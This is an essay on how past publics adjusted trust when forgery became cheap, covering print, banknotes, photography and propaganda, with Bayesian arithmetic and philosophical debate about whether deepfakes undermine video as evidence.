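# How past societies calibrated trust after forgery became cheap

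## The claim that publics adapt, and how history can test it

A forgery is a document, banknote, image or recording that someone has made or altered and passes off as genuine. For most of history, few people had the skill, time and equipment to make a convincing one. Since the fifteenth century, several inventions have made it easier, and in some cases forgery has become cheap, meaning that large numbers of people could produce fakes good enough to fool others. The printing press, engraved paper money and photography each brought some kind of evidence closer to that point, and after 1914 governments at war used such techniques for mass propaganda. Machine learning has now done the same for photographs, voices and video through deepfakes, which are realistic recordings made or altered with a computer model. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital manipulation, estimates that half of widely viewed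 internet content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026).

A common reply to worries about deepfakes is that publics adapt. A new kind of fake fools people for a time, the argument goes, but then they notice and discount it, as they did with earlier technologies. Because this argument rests on history, the historical record can test it. A public that has adapted well has calibrated trust, which means that people believe each source or item about as often as it deserves. People can become warier without coming close to this.

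### The optimist claim

The best-known version of the claim that publics adapt comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. Senator Josh Hawley later asked whether language models could help campaigns or foreign governments steer voters. Altman said he was "nervous about it" but thought that "people are able to adapt quite quickly" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). When Photoshop appeared, he said, people were "really quite fooled" for a while and then "pretty quickly developed an understanding that images might be photoshopped". He expected the new technology to be "like that, but on steroids", and said that coping with it would take responsible companies, regulation and public education.

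Altman did not tell the Senate that the public would manage unaided, and he offered no evidence about Photoshop. His story about it is a recollection of a period that CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) placed in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In his telling, people came to understand that images *might* be altered, but someone can know that and still have no idea whether a particular image is fake.

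In 2023 Altman described people learning to tell real media from generated media, but by 2025 he was describing people coming to mind the difference less. The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025) is a transcript of his interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram. She asked how a teenager in 2030 would know what was real, and brought up a clip of rabbits on a trampoline that viewers had enjoyed before they learned that AI had generated it. Altman mentions cryptographic signatures, which let a viewer check who released a file, but expects real and generated media to "gradually converge". He says that phones already process every photograph heavily, that people accept the result, and that the threshold for counting something as real "will just keep moving".

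That may well be right about rabbits, but it is much less persuasive about evidence. PetaPixel's *Sam Altman Says AI Images Are Just a Continuation of Photos* relays the objection that light from a scene has to strike a camera's sensor, and nothing comparable happens when a model generates a picture. A phone photo that flatters a face still shows that the face was there, which is usually what matters to a juror or a voter.

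Altman has also used adaptation as a reason to release the technology. In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire* (2025), he discussed OpenAI's video generator Sora and predicted video models that could "deepfake anyone". He thought this would "mostly be great", with "some adjustment that society has to go through". He argued that society and technology have to co-evolve, so people should get a taste of what is coming. This assumes that exposure to fakes teaches people to judge them, which can be checked against the historical record.

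Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects a slower and less comfortable process. In a long reflection that The Keyword dates to 31 December 2025, he writes that "it's going to take us years to adapt". In passages TechSpot quotes, he predicts that people will move from assuming that what they see is real to "starting with skepticism" and asking who is sharing it and why. He thinks platforms would have to help by showing where an account is, when it was created and what else it has posted, according to BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting ‘real media’ rather than AI content*.

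Philosophers dispute how far deepfakes damage video as evidence, and Harris offers a stronger argument for Mosseri's idea. *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict* argues that footage has always worked somewhat like testimony, so its force depends on who vouches for it. A clip from a reputable broadcaster is strong evidence, while the same clip from an anonymous account is weak evidence however lifelike it looks. Blanket doubt is therefore a mistake. Harris adds that the problem is solvable but may go unsolved, since people can distrust good sources and trust bad ones. This is probably the most defensible form of the optimist claim, but it is about what people ought to do, and doesn't show that publics have done it.

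### The pessimist reading of the same history

The historian Yuval Noah Harari draws the opposite lesson from print. He makes the argument in his 2024 book *Nexus* and summarized it in a conversation with Walter Isaacson, documented in Coconote's *Yuval Noah Harari on Information and AI*. Harari says that almost 200 years passed between the invention of print and the flowering of the scientific revolution, and that print's main effects in Europe during that time were religious wars and witch hunts. Hardly anyone read Copernicus, and the bestsellers were religious tracts and manuals for finding witches. Wink (2025), in *Information has no essential link to truth*, notes that *Nexus* compares *The Hammer of Witches* (1486) with Copernicus's *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* (1543), which it far outsold.

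The example rests on an economic argument. Truth takes time and money to establish and is often dull, whereas a tale of a satanic conspiracy among the neighbours is cheap to produce and sells. When a technology makes all information cheaper to produce, such tales multiply fastest. Truth recovered only once societies had built institutions, such as newspapers and scientific associations, that paid to sort true claims from false ones. Individual readers did not learn to do this themselves, and Harari doubts that they have since. In *Nexus*, he calls people today "as susceptible as our ancient ancestors to fantasy and delusion".

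Sales figures are also weak evidence of belief, because people may buy books they don't believe. The poor sales of Copernicus's book are little evidence of the public's appetite for truth, since it was a mathematical treatise that few people in any century could have followed. A fairer test would compare sales of accurate and inaccurate accounts of the same event. Whether print drove the witch hunts at all is a hard statistical question. In a review quoted by The Week, the historian Daniel Immerwahr says Harari has a "taste for provocative simplifications".

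Still, Harari also describes publics adapting, but over two centuries, while Altman expects it to take a few years. If Harari is right about the speed, the claim that publics adapt could be true and of little use to anyone now alive.

### When faking became cheap, and what became cheap

Four dates give the rough order of events.

- About 1450: print. Movable type let one European workshop turn out hundreds of identical copies of a text. Readers increasingly met news and argument without knowing the hand that wrote them or the person who carried them.
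- About 1800: banknotes. In 1797 the Bank of England stopped exchanging its notes for gold and began to issue £1 and £2 notes, so that people who had rarely handled paper money had to judge it. In the United States many separate banks issued notes of their own design, and a competent engraver could copy them.
- The 1840s: photography. Paris saw the first daguerreotypes, photographs on silvered metal plates, in 1839, and *Dream machine* (2026) counts roughly 100,000 made in that city alone by 1849. Alteration began almost at once; Taylor (2026), in *When Photographs Lie*, dates hand-colouring to the same decade.
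- 1914: mass propaganda. The warring governments set up offices to supply newspapers, posters and films to whole populations, at home and in neutral countries.

These dates mark when forgery began to get cheaper, a change that took decades and was never as steep as the present one. Forging banknotes still required a plate, a press and a steady hand, while making a deepfake may require only a typed sentence. The earlier cases are therefore weaker grounds for reassurance about deepfakes.

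They also differ in what became cheap. Print and wartime propaganda did most of their damage through false reports, which are untrue claims made without faked evidence. A coranto (an early printed news sheet, common in England and the Netherlands from about 1620) that announced a battle nobody had fought was a false report. So were the tales of night flights and devils in *The Hammer of Witches*, which was a genuine inquisitor's manual. A banknote printed from a copied plate is a forgery, and so is a photograph with a figure added. Genuine footage with a false caption is a false report, because the footage is unaltered. The everyday word "fake" covers both. Harris observes that most visual misinformation today consists of "cheap fakes", which include slowed-down video and lookalikes, both forgeries, as well as real clips presented in a false setting.

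The distinction between forged objects and false reports matters because people check them in different ways. Someone with a suspect banknote can hold it beside a good one and look for a flaw in the engraving. Someone who hears a rumour has to consider the teller's record or look for other reports that do not derive from the same source. Most of the evidence from before 1800 concerns false reports, and success at weighing rumours may not carry over to spotting forged objects.

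The gap narrows, however, as forgeries improve. Once fakes have no detectable flaws, viewers can judge a video only by its source and by corroboration, as they would judge someone's account of an event. Viewers of deepfakes are then more like early modern readers of doubtful news than like Victorian shopkeepers examining banknotes.

### Four possible outcomes

"Adapting" can mean several things, and the optimists rarely say which they mean. The illustrative numbers below start from a public that believes 80 of every 100 true items it meets and 40 of every 100 false ones. The 40-point difference is a simple measure of discernment, the ability to believe true items more than false ones.

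| Outcome | True items believed, of 100 | False items believed, of 100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Better discernment | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| General scepticism | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Partisan belief, items that help one's own side | 95 | 55 | 40 |
| Partisan belief, items that hurt it | 65 | 25 | 40 |
| No change | 80 | 40 | 40 |

The optimist claim requires better discernment. General scepticism lowers belief in true and false items alike, with no gain in discernment. In both rows, false items fool half as many people as before, so we can't tell the two apart just from evidence that fakes stopped working. We also need to know what happened to belief in genuine items, which Altman's Photoshop story leaves out.

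Scepticism of this kind has a drawback, which Harris describes using the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron's term "the liar's dividend", meaning the advantage a guilty person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of public reactions during Sudan's conflict, similarly distinguishes actual deepfakes, which lead people to believe something false, from the mere suspicion of deepfakes, which feeds a general scepticism in which people reject what is true. The study infers beliefs from social media comments and includes a warning to treat such inferences with caution.

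Partisan belief means accepting or rejecting evidence according to which side it helps. If half the items in the example favour a person's own side, the averages are still 80 and 40, so a survey that ignored sides would show no change. Harris suggests that viewers who want to believe a crudely faked video may overlook even obvious signs of manipulation.

If a public's judgement stays the same as fakes multiply, a larger share of what it believes will be false. When one item in 100 is false, the public in the example is wrong about roughly one in 200 of the items it believes. When half of all items are false, which is Farid's figure for widely viewed content online, it is wrong about a third of them.

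### Who adapts, and how anyone could know

Altman and Harari both speak loosely of what people or societies learn, which could refer to two different processes. Individuals may become better judges, or institutions such as courts, newspapers and banks may change their rules so that fewer fakes reach individuals. A bank can redesign its notes, and a court can require a witness to vouch for a photograph under oath. American newspapers did something similar when they made "faking" a term of professional reproach, a history that Habgood-Coote (2023), in *What the deep history of deepfakes tells us about trust in images*, draws from the work of the historian Andie Tucher.

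Harari relies entirely on this second process. In another interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*, he gives scientists, journalists and judges the task of sorting truth from the flood of information, and says "only institutions" have ever managed such problems. Mosseri's proposal to show more about each account is also institutional, and two of the three remedies Altman listed for the Senate were for companies and regulators to carry out.

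Protection that comes from an institution lasts only while the institution works and people rely on it. Readers whose newspaper filtered out faked photographs for eighty years may have learned nothing about spotting them, and would then be as easily fooled as anyone else on a platform without editors. A drop in the number of people fooled by fakes is not evidence that people have become better at spotting them unless better filtering has been ruled out.

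Historians would ideally ask individuals what they believed, but regular polling of representative samples began only in the 1930s, with George Gallup founding his American polling institute in 1935. American newspapers had run straw polls since 1824, but these mostly asked how people would vote and counted whoever happened to answer. For earlier centuries the evidence is indirect. Letters and diaries show how particular people weighed the news, though the writers were mostly literate and well off. Court files also record ordinary people, but usually when something had gone wrong. Counts of trials and riots show what whole regions did, but historians can only guess from them what people believed. The prices at which merchants accepted doubtful banknotes are more revealing in one respect, because merchants lost money when they judged badly. Polls, interviews and wartime archives cover the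 twentieth century. Natural and controlled experiments can come closer to isolating cause and effect, but they cover later media and shorter periods.

All of the older material is biased because it identifies only the forgeries that somebody exposed. The best forgeries may still be archived as genuine documents, so past publics will tend to look better at spotting fakes than they were.

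## Theory: what cheap forgery should do to trust

Historians need a standard for judging whether a past public adapted well to forgery. People may trust a kind of evidence less because they have panicked or because it has become less reliable. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, helps tell these cases apart by giving the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies. Philosophers have used related reasoning to argue about deepfakes, and much of their dispute is about what trust in recordings was based on before deepfakes existed.

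### What a photograph is worth

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, because it is true once for every nine times it is false. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose there is a rumour that a minister met secretly with a foreign agent, and 10% of such rumours are true. Then a photograph appears that seems to show the meeting. If the meeting happened, the chance of such a photograph coming to light is 0.5. If it didn't, the chance is only 0.005, because few people have the skill and money to fake one. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.005 = 100, so the odds that the meeting took place rise from 1:9 to 100:9, and a viewer should be about 92% sure that it did.

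If faking becomes cheap, anyone with a grudge against the minister can make the picture. The chance of seeing a photograph of a meeting that never happened then rises to 0.25, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, and a photograph raises the odds that the meeting happened only to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Of 1,000 such rumours, 100 are true, and 50 of those come with a genuine photograph. Among the 900 false rumours, four or five come with a fake when faking is costly, and 225 do when it is cheap. In the cheap case, only 50 of the 275 photographs are genuine.

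After forgery becomes cheap, a viewer with no other evidence should believe genuine photographs far less, even though they are as numerous and accurate as before. A steep fall in belief in true photographs can therefore be the correct response, and a poll alone could not show whether it was an error.

Correct reasoning doesn't preserve the ability to tell true rumours from false ones either. While faking is costly, a perfect reasoner who also draws the right conclusion when no photograph turns up gives true rumours an average probability of 49% and false ones 6%, a gap of 43 points. Once faking is cheap, the averages are 13% and 10%. Thinking harder about the photographs cannot recover the lost 40 points. That takes information from elsewhere, such as the identity of whoever supplied the picture or an editor's screening out of fakes.

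Dismissing all photographs is a bigger mistake when fakes are rarer. In the extreme case above, someone who ignores them stays at 10% when the right answer is 18%, a small error. If the chance of a fake were 0.05, the right answer would be 53%, and the error would be large. Most historical cases probably fall in this middle range, where habitual disbelief discards a good deal of useful evidence.

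Weak evidence also does little to settle disagreements. Suppose an opponent of the minister starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the meeting happened, and a supporter thinks there is a 2% chance. If faking is costly, the photograph raises their estimates to 99% and 67%, so both now think the meeting probably happened. If faking is cheap, it raises them only to 67% and 4%, and they still disagree even though both have reasoned correctly. A public that splits along party lines over a contested picture may therefore be showing partisan reasoning, but not necessarily.

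### Doubting everything, or sorting the sources

The table starts with 1,000 hypothetical printed reports. Careful printers produced 500, of which 95% are true, and careless printers produced the other 500, of which 35% are true. A reader is wrong when they believe a false report or disbelieve a true one. The last column shows the results if printing becomes cheaper and the careless printers triple their output.

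| What the reader believes | Wrong, of 1,000 reports | Wrong, of 2,000 reports, after careless output triples |
|---|---|---|
| Every report | 350 (35%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| No report | 650 (65%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Only the careful printers' reports | 200 (20%) | 550 (27.5%) |
| Only the careless printers' reports | 800 (80%) | 1,450 (72.5%) |

Moving from believing everything to believing nothing produces more errors in the smaller pile and the same number in the larger one. Treating every report as 65% likely to be true gets the average right but doesn't help the reader judge any particular report. Sorting reliable printers from unreliable ones reduces errors, and it helps more as false reports multiply. This arithmetic supports Harris's advice to judge footage by who vouches for it. The discounts American merchants put on doubtful banknotes before 1863 are a record of their attempts at such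 sorting with money at stake. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate skill at sorting from a general readiness to believe.

Sorting printers helps only if the reader does it accurately enough. A reader who misjudges a quarter of them, taking careful ones for careless and the reverse, makes 350 errors in the smaller pile, as many as someone who believes everything, and a reader who misjudges more than a quarter does worse. Sceptics who reject the reliable press and trust a pamphleteer they like may well consider themselves careful readers, but they end up near the bottom row of the table.

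### Why copies are not corroboration

A reader who can't judge a source can look for others that agree with it. Suppose a reader hears news of a naval battle and starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, that it happened. Each report of the battle has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning it is three times as probable if the battle happened as if it didn't. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which gives 27 to 4, or about 87%. But if three printers all printed the same letter, they supply only one independent report, and the odds rise to just 3 to 4, or about 43%. A reader who counts three reports is then about twice as confident as the evidence allows.

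Reports of a battle are independent if, given whether the battle happened, the appearance of one doesn't change the probability of the others. Independent reports of a real battle will still tend to agree, because it happened. Reports that agree because they share a letter or a forger are not independent. A copied report can still add evidence if the copier checked the story before printing it, because a false story would then have been less likely to appear. Corantos often took their foreign news from the same letters, and the diaries and correspondence of the time may show whether readers noticed.

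Cheap forgery makes it easy to fake agreement between sources. An incident from 2016 shows how well video corroboration used to work. A reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, then Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm, and the campaign answered that none of the 100 or more cameras and reporters present had captured it. Journalists found two recordings from different angles that showed what she had described. The philosopher Regina Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that the recordings settled the matter because nobody could have faked footage overnight to fit a new accusation. Harris points out that generative AI could produce any number of videos of an invented event, all consistent with one another. Their agreement would then add little evidence, because they could all come from one source.

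### When a seller of news protects a reputation

Sorting sources works only if some sellers of news have a reason to be careful. Suppose a printer earns 10 shillings a week from regular buyers and could earn an extra 40 shillings once by inventing a victory. If readers discover half of all such inventions and then stay away for a year, the printer's expected loss is half of 520 shillings, or 260. That is much more than the 40 shillings gained, so the printer has a good reason to print the truth.

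The reason to be honest disappears when these conditions change. A printer who leaves the title page unsigned has no regular buyers to lose. If readers discover only one invention in 20, the expected loss is 26 shillings, and lying is profitable. Cheap production has opposing effects, because it brings in sellers with no name to protect but also gives anyone who checks stories more of them to check.

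Buyers who want agreeable news can remove the printer's incentive to be honest, even when the printer signs every page and readers discover half of the lies. If only one regular in ten minds having read a false report of victory, the printer's expected loss is again 26 shillings. Honesty can even cost more than lying, since the printer loses 52 shillings if one regular in ten gives up the paper for a year after a true report of a defeat. The philosopher Tom Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, thinks that much of the American political audience now prefers sources that confirm what it already believes.

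The same buyer may want comfort on one subject and accuracy on another. A merchant deciding whether to insure a ship could lose money by relying on false news. If he subscribed to avvisi, the handwritten newsletters that first appeared in Italian cities in the sixteenth century, the writer could lose him as a customer. One would therefore expect reports of prices and shipping to be more accurate than reports of massacres by the other side.

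Biologists have studied a similar problem in animals. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) lists four things that keep animal signals mostly honest. Sender and receiver may want the same outcome, as a parent bird and its hungry chicks do. The signal may be physically hard to fake, as when rival spiders reveal their weight by shaking a web. A faker may lose more than it gains. And other animals may punish cheats, as rhesus monkeys do when they harass a companion that finds food and fails to call. Losing subscribers is the same kind of penalty for a printer, and it too depends on others finding out and caring.

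### Do videos now carry less information?

The minister's photograph is an example of what worries Don Fallis in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). Fallis borrows an account of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, on which a signal carries the information that something is true if the signal is more probable when it is true than when it is false. The larger the difference, the more information the signal carries. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical literature, explains this with snakes. The red, yellow and black bands of a coral snake carry the information that it is venomous. If harmless king snakes with similar bands multiply, the bands carry less of that information, even though no coral snake has changed.

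Fallis argues that deepfakes similarly reduce how much viewers can learn from genuine videos. Some people will believe fakes, others will not believe genuine footage, and even those who still believe genuine footage will have less justification.

Sorell replies that a fake does no damage until it reaches somebody. A thousand deepfakes of a minor actor in a Moldovan television drama don't change the beliefs of a Londoner who has never heard of the actor. Some deepfakes also aren't misleading. An educational film might use a synthetic Franklin Roosevelt to act out what Roosevelt really did, and copies of it could outnumber the original photographs without leaving anybody worse informed about him.

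These are fair objections to treating all videos as one pool, but they refine Fallis's argument rather than refute it. The relevant likelihood ratio is for a particular clip reaching a particular viewer by a particular route. Since 2017 it may hardly have changed for someone who watches only what a careful broadcaster has checked, but it may have fallen a long way for someone scrolling through strangers' clips about a famous politician. Sorell also suggests that people already hesitate over anything they hear about celebrities, because so much of it is gossip, and counts this as protection against deepfakes. But this hesitation is general scepticism, which is one of the harms Fallis describes.

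Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes make false signals more common, but doubt that this matters much. A signalling system can survive many fakes if falling for one does little harm and missing a genuine signal does a lot. Bees should keep visiting flowers even if most are empty mimics, so long as the mimics don't harm them. Fakers, like honest signallers, also need signals to stay fairly reliable, since a harmless snake that mimics a venomous one gains nothing from its stripes once predators stop fearing them.

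That makes total collapse less likely, but accuracy could still be low. No single faker has a reason to hold back for the good of the rest, so fakes could keep multiplying until trust was barely worthwhile. The argument also depends on fakers wanting to be believed. Rini describes authoritarian governments that want people to stop trusting any source, and for them a collapse would be a success. The biology probably fits forged banknotes better, since no ordinary forger gains when shopkeepers refuse all paper money.

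Some philosophers ask whether beliefs based on videos are knowledge, which takes more than calibrated trust. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, use a well-known puzzle about a driver who passes a row of barns, almost all of them painted fronts, and happens to look at a real one. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but mostly by luck, so many philosophers deny that this belief is knowledge. A true belief based on a genuine video among fakes could fall short of knowledge for the same reason. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, considers whether a low probability of meeting a fake would make such beliefs knowledge, and finds that this reply doesn't fit the leading theory of luck, which defines luck by how easily an error could have happened, not how probable it was. Calibrated trust requires only the probability. If one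 clip in 1,000 is fake, viewers should believe nearly all clips, whether or not their beliefs count as knowledge.

### Recordings as a backstop for honesty

Rini is less concerned with the beliefs people take from videos than with how recordings affect testimony, or what people tell each other. Most of what anyone knows comes from testimony. It works because people expect speakers to be sincere and competent, and a speaker who fails gets a reputation as a liar or an idiot. Recordings strengthen this arrangement by acting as what Rini calls an epistemic backstop, a check for when testimony fails.

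Recordings keep testimony honest in two ways. Sometimes a recording corrects a particular lie, as in 1974, when a White House tape showed that Richard Nixon, despite months of denials, had ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's Watergate inquiry. People are also more careful in what they claim about an event when they know it may have been recorded, and Rini thinks this effect is more important. Deepfakes would weaken both. Rini expects a series of "backstop crises", in which public figures try to benefit from the liar's dividend by calling a tape fake, and nobody can settle whether it is real. In time speakers would learn that they no longer need to fear recordings, and ordinary testimony would become less honest.

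This rests on the claim that a recording is evidence independent of anyone's word. Rini remembered a Greek temple in Sicily differently from how a painting showed it, and a photograph confirmed that the painter had moved things for the sake of the composition. The painting relied on the painter's word, while the photograph was more like seeing the temple again. Cavedon-Taylor quotes the philosopher Richard Moran, who argues that a photograph keeps its value as evidence even if the photographer doesn't offer it as a true record, whereas a statement that nobody stands behind is hardly a reason to believe anything. If deepfakes make a video only as trustworthy as whoever posted it, people can't use it to check what others say.

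Rini makes four arguments against the comparison with Photoshop that Altman offered the Senate. First, moving pictures with sound grip people more than stills, so losing confidence in them will be more of a shock. Second, machine learning can quickly produce a fake in response to a challenge, such as the one the Trump campaign issued over Lewandowski. Third, it can produce so many conflicting versions of an event that people give up trying to judge. The fourth argument is the most damaging to the optimists. People could cope with losing confidence in photographs because they still had video to check them against. When a picture in 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger on stage, a journalist looked for footage. "We're falling down one ledge at a time," Rini told a reporter for Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), and it wasn't clear that people would have anything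 to check video against.

If that is right, the calm that followed Photoshop is poor evidence that people learned to judge photographs. They may only have switched to a related kind of evidence that was still hard to fake.

Sorell thinks Rini exaggerates how much recordings ever did to keep speakers honest. Most conversation is trivial, and few speakers moderate their claims for fear of being recorded. If a man in a bar leaves a voicemail saying that he is working late, the voicemail does little to keep him honest with a casual acquaintance. If a car park camera films him walking drunk to his car and the police then stop him, he may well tell the truth, but probably because of what the police can do to him. Sorell thinks recordings help to settle disputed testimony in courts and in some journalism, but do not support testimony in general.

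This correction seems reasonable. Rini only "suspects" that lying has declined since recording became widespread, and offers no measurement. But most of the political damage would involve disputed testimony, so the narrower version of the backstop is still worth worrying about.

Sorell's other reply is less convincing. He argues that the Watergate tape worked because in 1974 most Americans followed a few news organisations that agreed on the facts. Today's audience has no such common focus, and millions of people deny or explain away the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, much of which they could watch live. He asks what further harm deepfakes could do. Yet he also notes that recordings served as corroboration in the criminal cases that followed, so they failed to persuade committed partisans but still worked in court. He also cites a secret tape that became some of the most compelling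 evidence against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Sorell observes that the poor sound made it more believable, because it was what one would expect from a hidden microphone, but a forger could imitate that too.

Some people would lose more than others. Rini credits Daniel Saunders with the point that recordings have let people whose word others discount, such as Black Americans filming police violence, confront a public that would not otherwise have believed them. Judging a video by its source is good advice on average, but it leads people to doubt truthful strangers who have no reputation.

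Rini grants that people had norms for testimony before the nineteenth century and that these might have been adequate, but worries about returning to them, since nobody alive has practiced them. The first known sound recording dates from 1857, and the oldest surviving film from 1888. Evidence of how earlier readers judged news can therefore show whether people managed without recordings to check testimony against, but not how a public used to having recordings would cope if it could no longer rely on them.

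### Trust in the people behind the camera

Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that viewers always depended on many people to make, edit and show recordings properly, so videos never let them bypass other people. Habgood-Coote reads Rini as describing a change of kind, from something like seeing an event to something like being told about it, and Fallis as describing a change of degree. Habgood-Coote also sees a change of degree, but because of this dependence on other people, which is a different reason from Fallis's.

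The argument draws on two other philosophers. Dominic Lopes noted in 2016 that digital manipulation was already easy and had caused no catastrophe. He credited the customs of people who use photographs as evidence, who consider altering a picture unprofessional and punish it. Sandy Goldberg supplies the more general theory, using instruments such as thermometers and watches as examples. Someone who reads a thermometer isn't trusting any particular person, but the reading is only as good as the work of the people who design, calibrate and maintain thermometers. Goldberg calls this diffuse reliance, and Habgood-Coote extends it to cameras. Until the 1980s, for example, manufacturers set up colour film to reproduce white skin accurately, so even unforged photographs often misled viewers by hiding dark faces in shadow.

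If trust in recordings rests on such customs, deepfakes are another way of breaking rules that people already broke with misleading edits, false captions and altered speeds. Habgood-Coote adds that anyone who thinks deepfakes destroy all knowledge from video would have to say the same about photographs from the period before press photographers turned against manipulation, when it was common.

That last step is too quick, because the fact that forgeries have always existed doesn't show that their number makes no difference. A recording's value as evidence depends on how often fakes turn up, and a medium can remain useful at a likelihood ratio of 20 but not at 2. Habgood-Coote's other reassurance, that most deepfakes were "superbly janky" and good ones took skilled impersonators and a lot of editing, described the technology in 2023 and is now badly out of date.

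The claim about customs holds up better, and historians can test it. If Lopes and Goldberg are right, trust should follow the condition of newsrooms, courts and laboratories more closely than it follows the technology. It should recover after a wave of fakes if the people who handle evidence start punishing faking, even if faking stays easy. Fallis's argument, taken alone, implies that trust would not recover until fakes became rarer or easier to detect. The two can be reconciled, because a newspaper that fires fakers lowers the chance of a fake reaching its readers, and so raises the likelihood ratio of what it prints.

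Habgood-Coote also questions whether testimony needs a different kind of evidence, such as recordings, to back it up. People might instead check many sources of testimony against one another, in which case losing recordings as a special category of evidence would not be such a disaster. The arithmetic of the naval battle supports this, as long as enough of the sources are independent.

It is harder to say how far such customs can reach. A press photographer can lose a job, but someone who posts a deepfake from an anonymous account is in the same position as a printer who left the title page unsigned. Habgood-Coote hopes that online communities can do some of the policing, and cites Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett, who in 2014 started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose Twitter accounts falsely claiming to belong to Black people. Volunteers can unmask an account this way, but whether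 that deters its owner depends on how easily they can open another.

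## Letters, diaries and court records: how news was judged, 1550 to 1700

In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries the printing trade brought Europeans more and more news, some of it false, including reports of victories that had not happened and of the deaths of kings who were still alive. A few readers wrote down how they decided what to believe. For everyone else, historians have to rely on court files and accounts of the panics that rumours caused.

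### The credit of the messenger

Before print, people judged a report largely by who delivered it. *The Invention of News* (Pettegree, 2014), a history of the European news trade from about 1400 to 1800, describes a medieval public that generally trusted speech more than writing. A friend or a known messenger staked his reputation on what he said, unlike the writer of an unsigned letter. According to a Tudor chronicler, two Welsh monasteries a hundred miles apart used to exchange messengers every third year, and each man stayed a week to share the news.

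People knew that messengers could have their own interests. A cleric who told the abbot Bernard of Clairvaux about a distant bishop's election might have backed one of the candidates, and a merchant might hope to move a price. A listener who knew the messenger could allow for this, but only the powerful could afford couriers or count on dependants to write to them. Everyone else got their news in taverns and marketplaces.

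In the sixteenth century printers began to sell news to this wider public in short, cheap pamphlets. Pettegree argues that commercial print broke the link between a report's credit and the teller's reputation. Buyers often did not know whose account they were reading, and sellers had reasons to distort it. Lively accounts sold better. To stay in business, printers reported their own prince's victories and left out his defeats, and after the Reformation Protestant and Catholic news sellers increasingly printed only reports from their own side. Most people bought a pamphlet only when something exciting had happened, so a printer whose story proved false had few regular customers to lose.

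### Twelve accounts of the fall of Neuss

Herman Weinsberg of Cologne wrote an enormous chronicle of his family and his times. He did not belong to the city's ruling circle, so he relied for news on friends and on pamphlets he bought. He collected conflicting reports and tried to work out the "general opinion". Pettegree remarks that Cologne's magistrates and Europe's princely courts did much the same.

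In 1585 soldiers of the Protestant archbishop Truchsess captured the nearby town of Neuss by surprise. Weinsberg heard twelve accounts of how they had slipped in unnoticed. He questioned eyewitnesses, who each told their own story. The city council sent one messenger after another, but none could get into the town. Weinsberg eventually decided that the truth might never come out. He wrote that a person could truly know only what he had seen and heard himself, where he was at the time, and that a story from anyone else might be faulty.

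This is good judgement by almost any standard. Weinsberg believed that Neuss had fallen, which was common to all twelve accounts, and withheld belief only about the details on which they conflicted. But little depended on his answer, and he could take as long as he liked. French Protestants who heard in August 1572 that Catholics were massacring their fellow believers couldn't wait for a second report, because they might be the next victims.

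### News for people with money at stake

Sellers of avvisi faced Weinsberg's problem every week. The most successful ran shops where scribes made several dozen copies at a time for clients including rulers and their advisers. When these sellers first received word of a major event, they passed it on with a warning that "this report is not yet confirmed". Rulers paid handsomely for the earliest word, then often waited for a second or third report before they acted. The warning let them have the news early and still know how little they could rely on it.

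These expensive handwritten services prospered in many parts of Europe well into the second half of the eighteenth century, despite competition from print. Pettegree argues that they lasted because pamphlets were no use to anyone who had to act on the news. A merchant about to send goods along a road needed to know if his prince had lost a battle there. The services' survival is roughly what we would expect if customers who lose money by believing false news keep the sellers honest. It doesn't prove that the avvisi were accurate, since subscribers also paid for speed and confidentiality, but people who could afford to compare several services thought them worth the price.

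The first printed newspaper began as a handwritten newsletter. In 1605 its publisher, the Strasbourg bookseller Johann Carolus, told the city council that he had already printed twelve issues and asked for a monopoly. The earliest surviving copies, from 1609, keep the newsletter's form, with short items under headings such as "From Rome, 27 December". A careful reader could see where each report came from and how old it was. This format gave readers more help in weighing a report than any other, but they enjoyed it least. Most found it baffling, because there were no headlines and no explanation of who the Duke of Sessa was, for example, or why his arrival in Florence mattered. More than twenty German towns had newspapers within thirty years, but many of the early ones lost money and soon closed.

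### From honour to comparison

English readers had to find new ways to judge news as they came to know less about who had written it. Randall (2008), in *Credibility in Elizabethan and Early Stuart Military News*, traces this change through hundreds of newsletters, pamphlets, corantos and news diaries. At first, news of war travelled mainly in letters between gentlemen, and readers relied on the writer's honour. Randall compares these gentlemen with the early scientists in the historian Steven Shapin's work, who sometimes left a disagreement vague to spare one another's honour. Such courtesy keeps a correspondence friendly but makes it harder to establish facts such as who won a battle.

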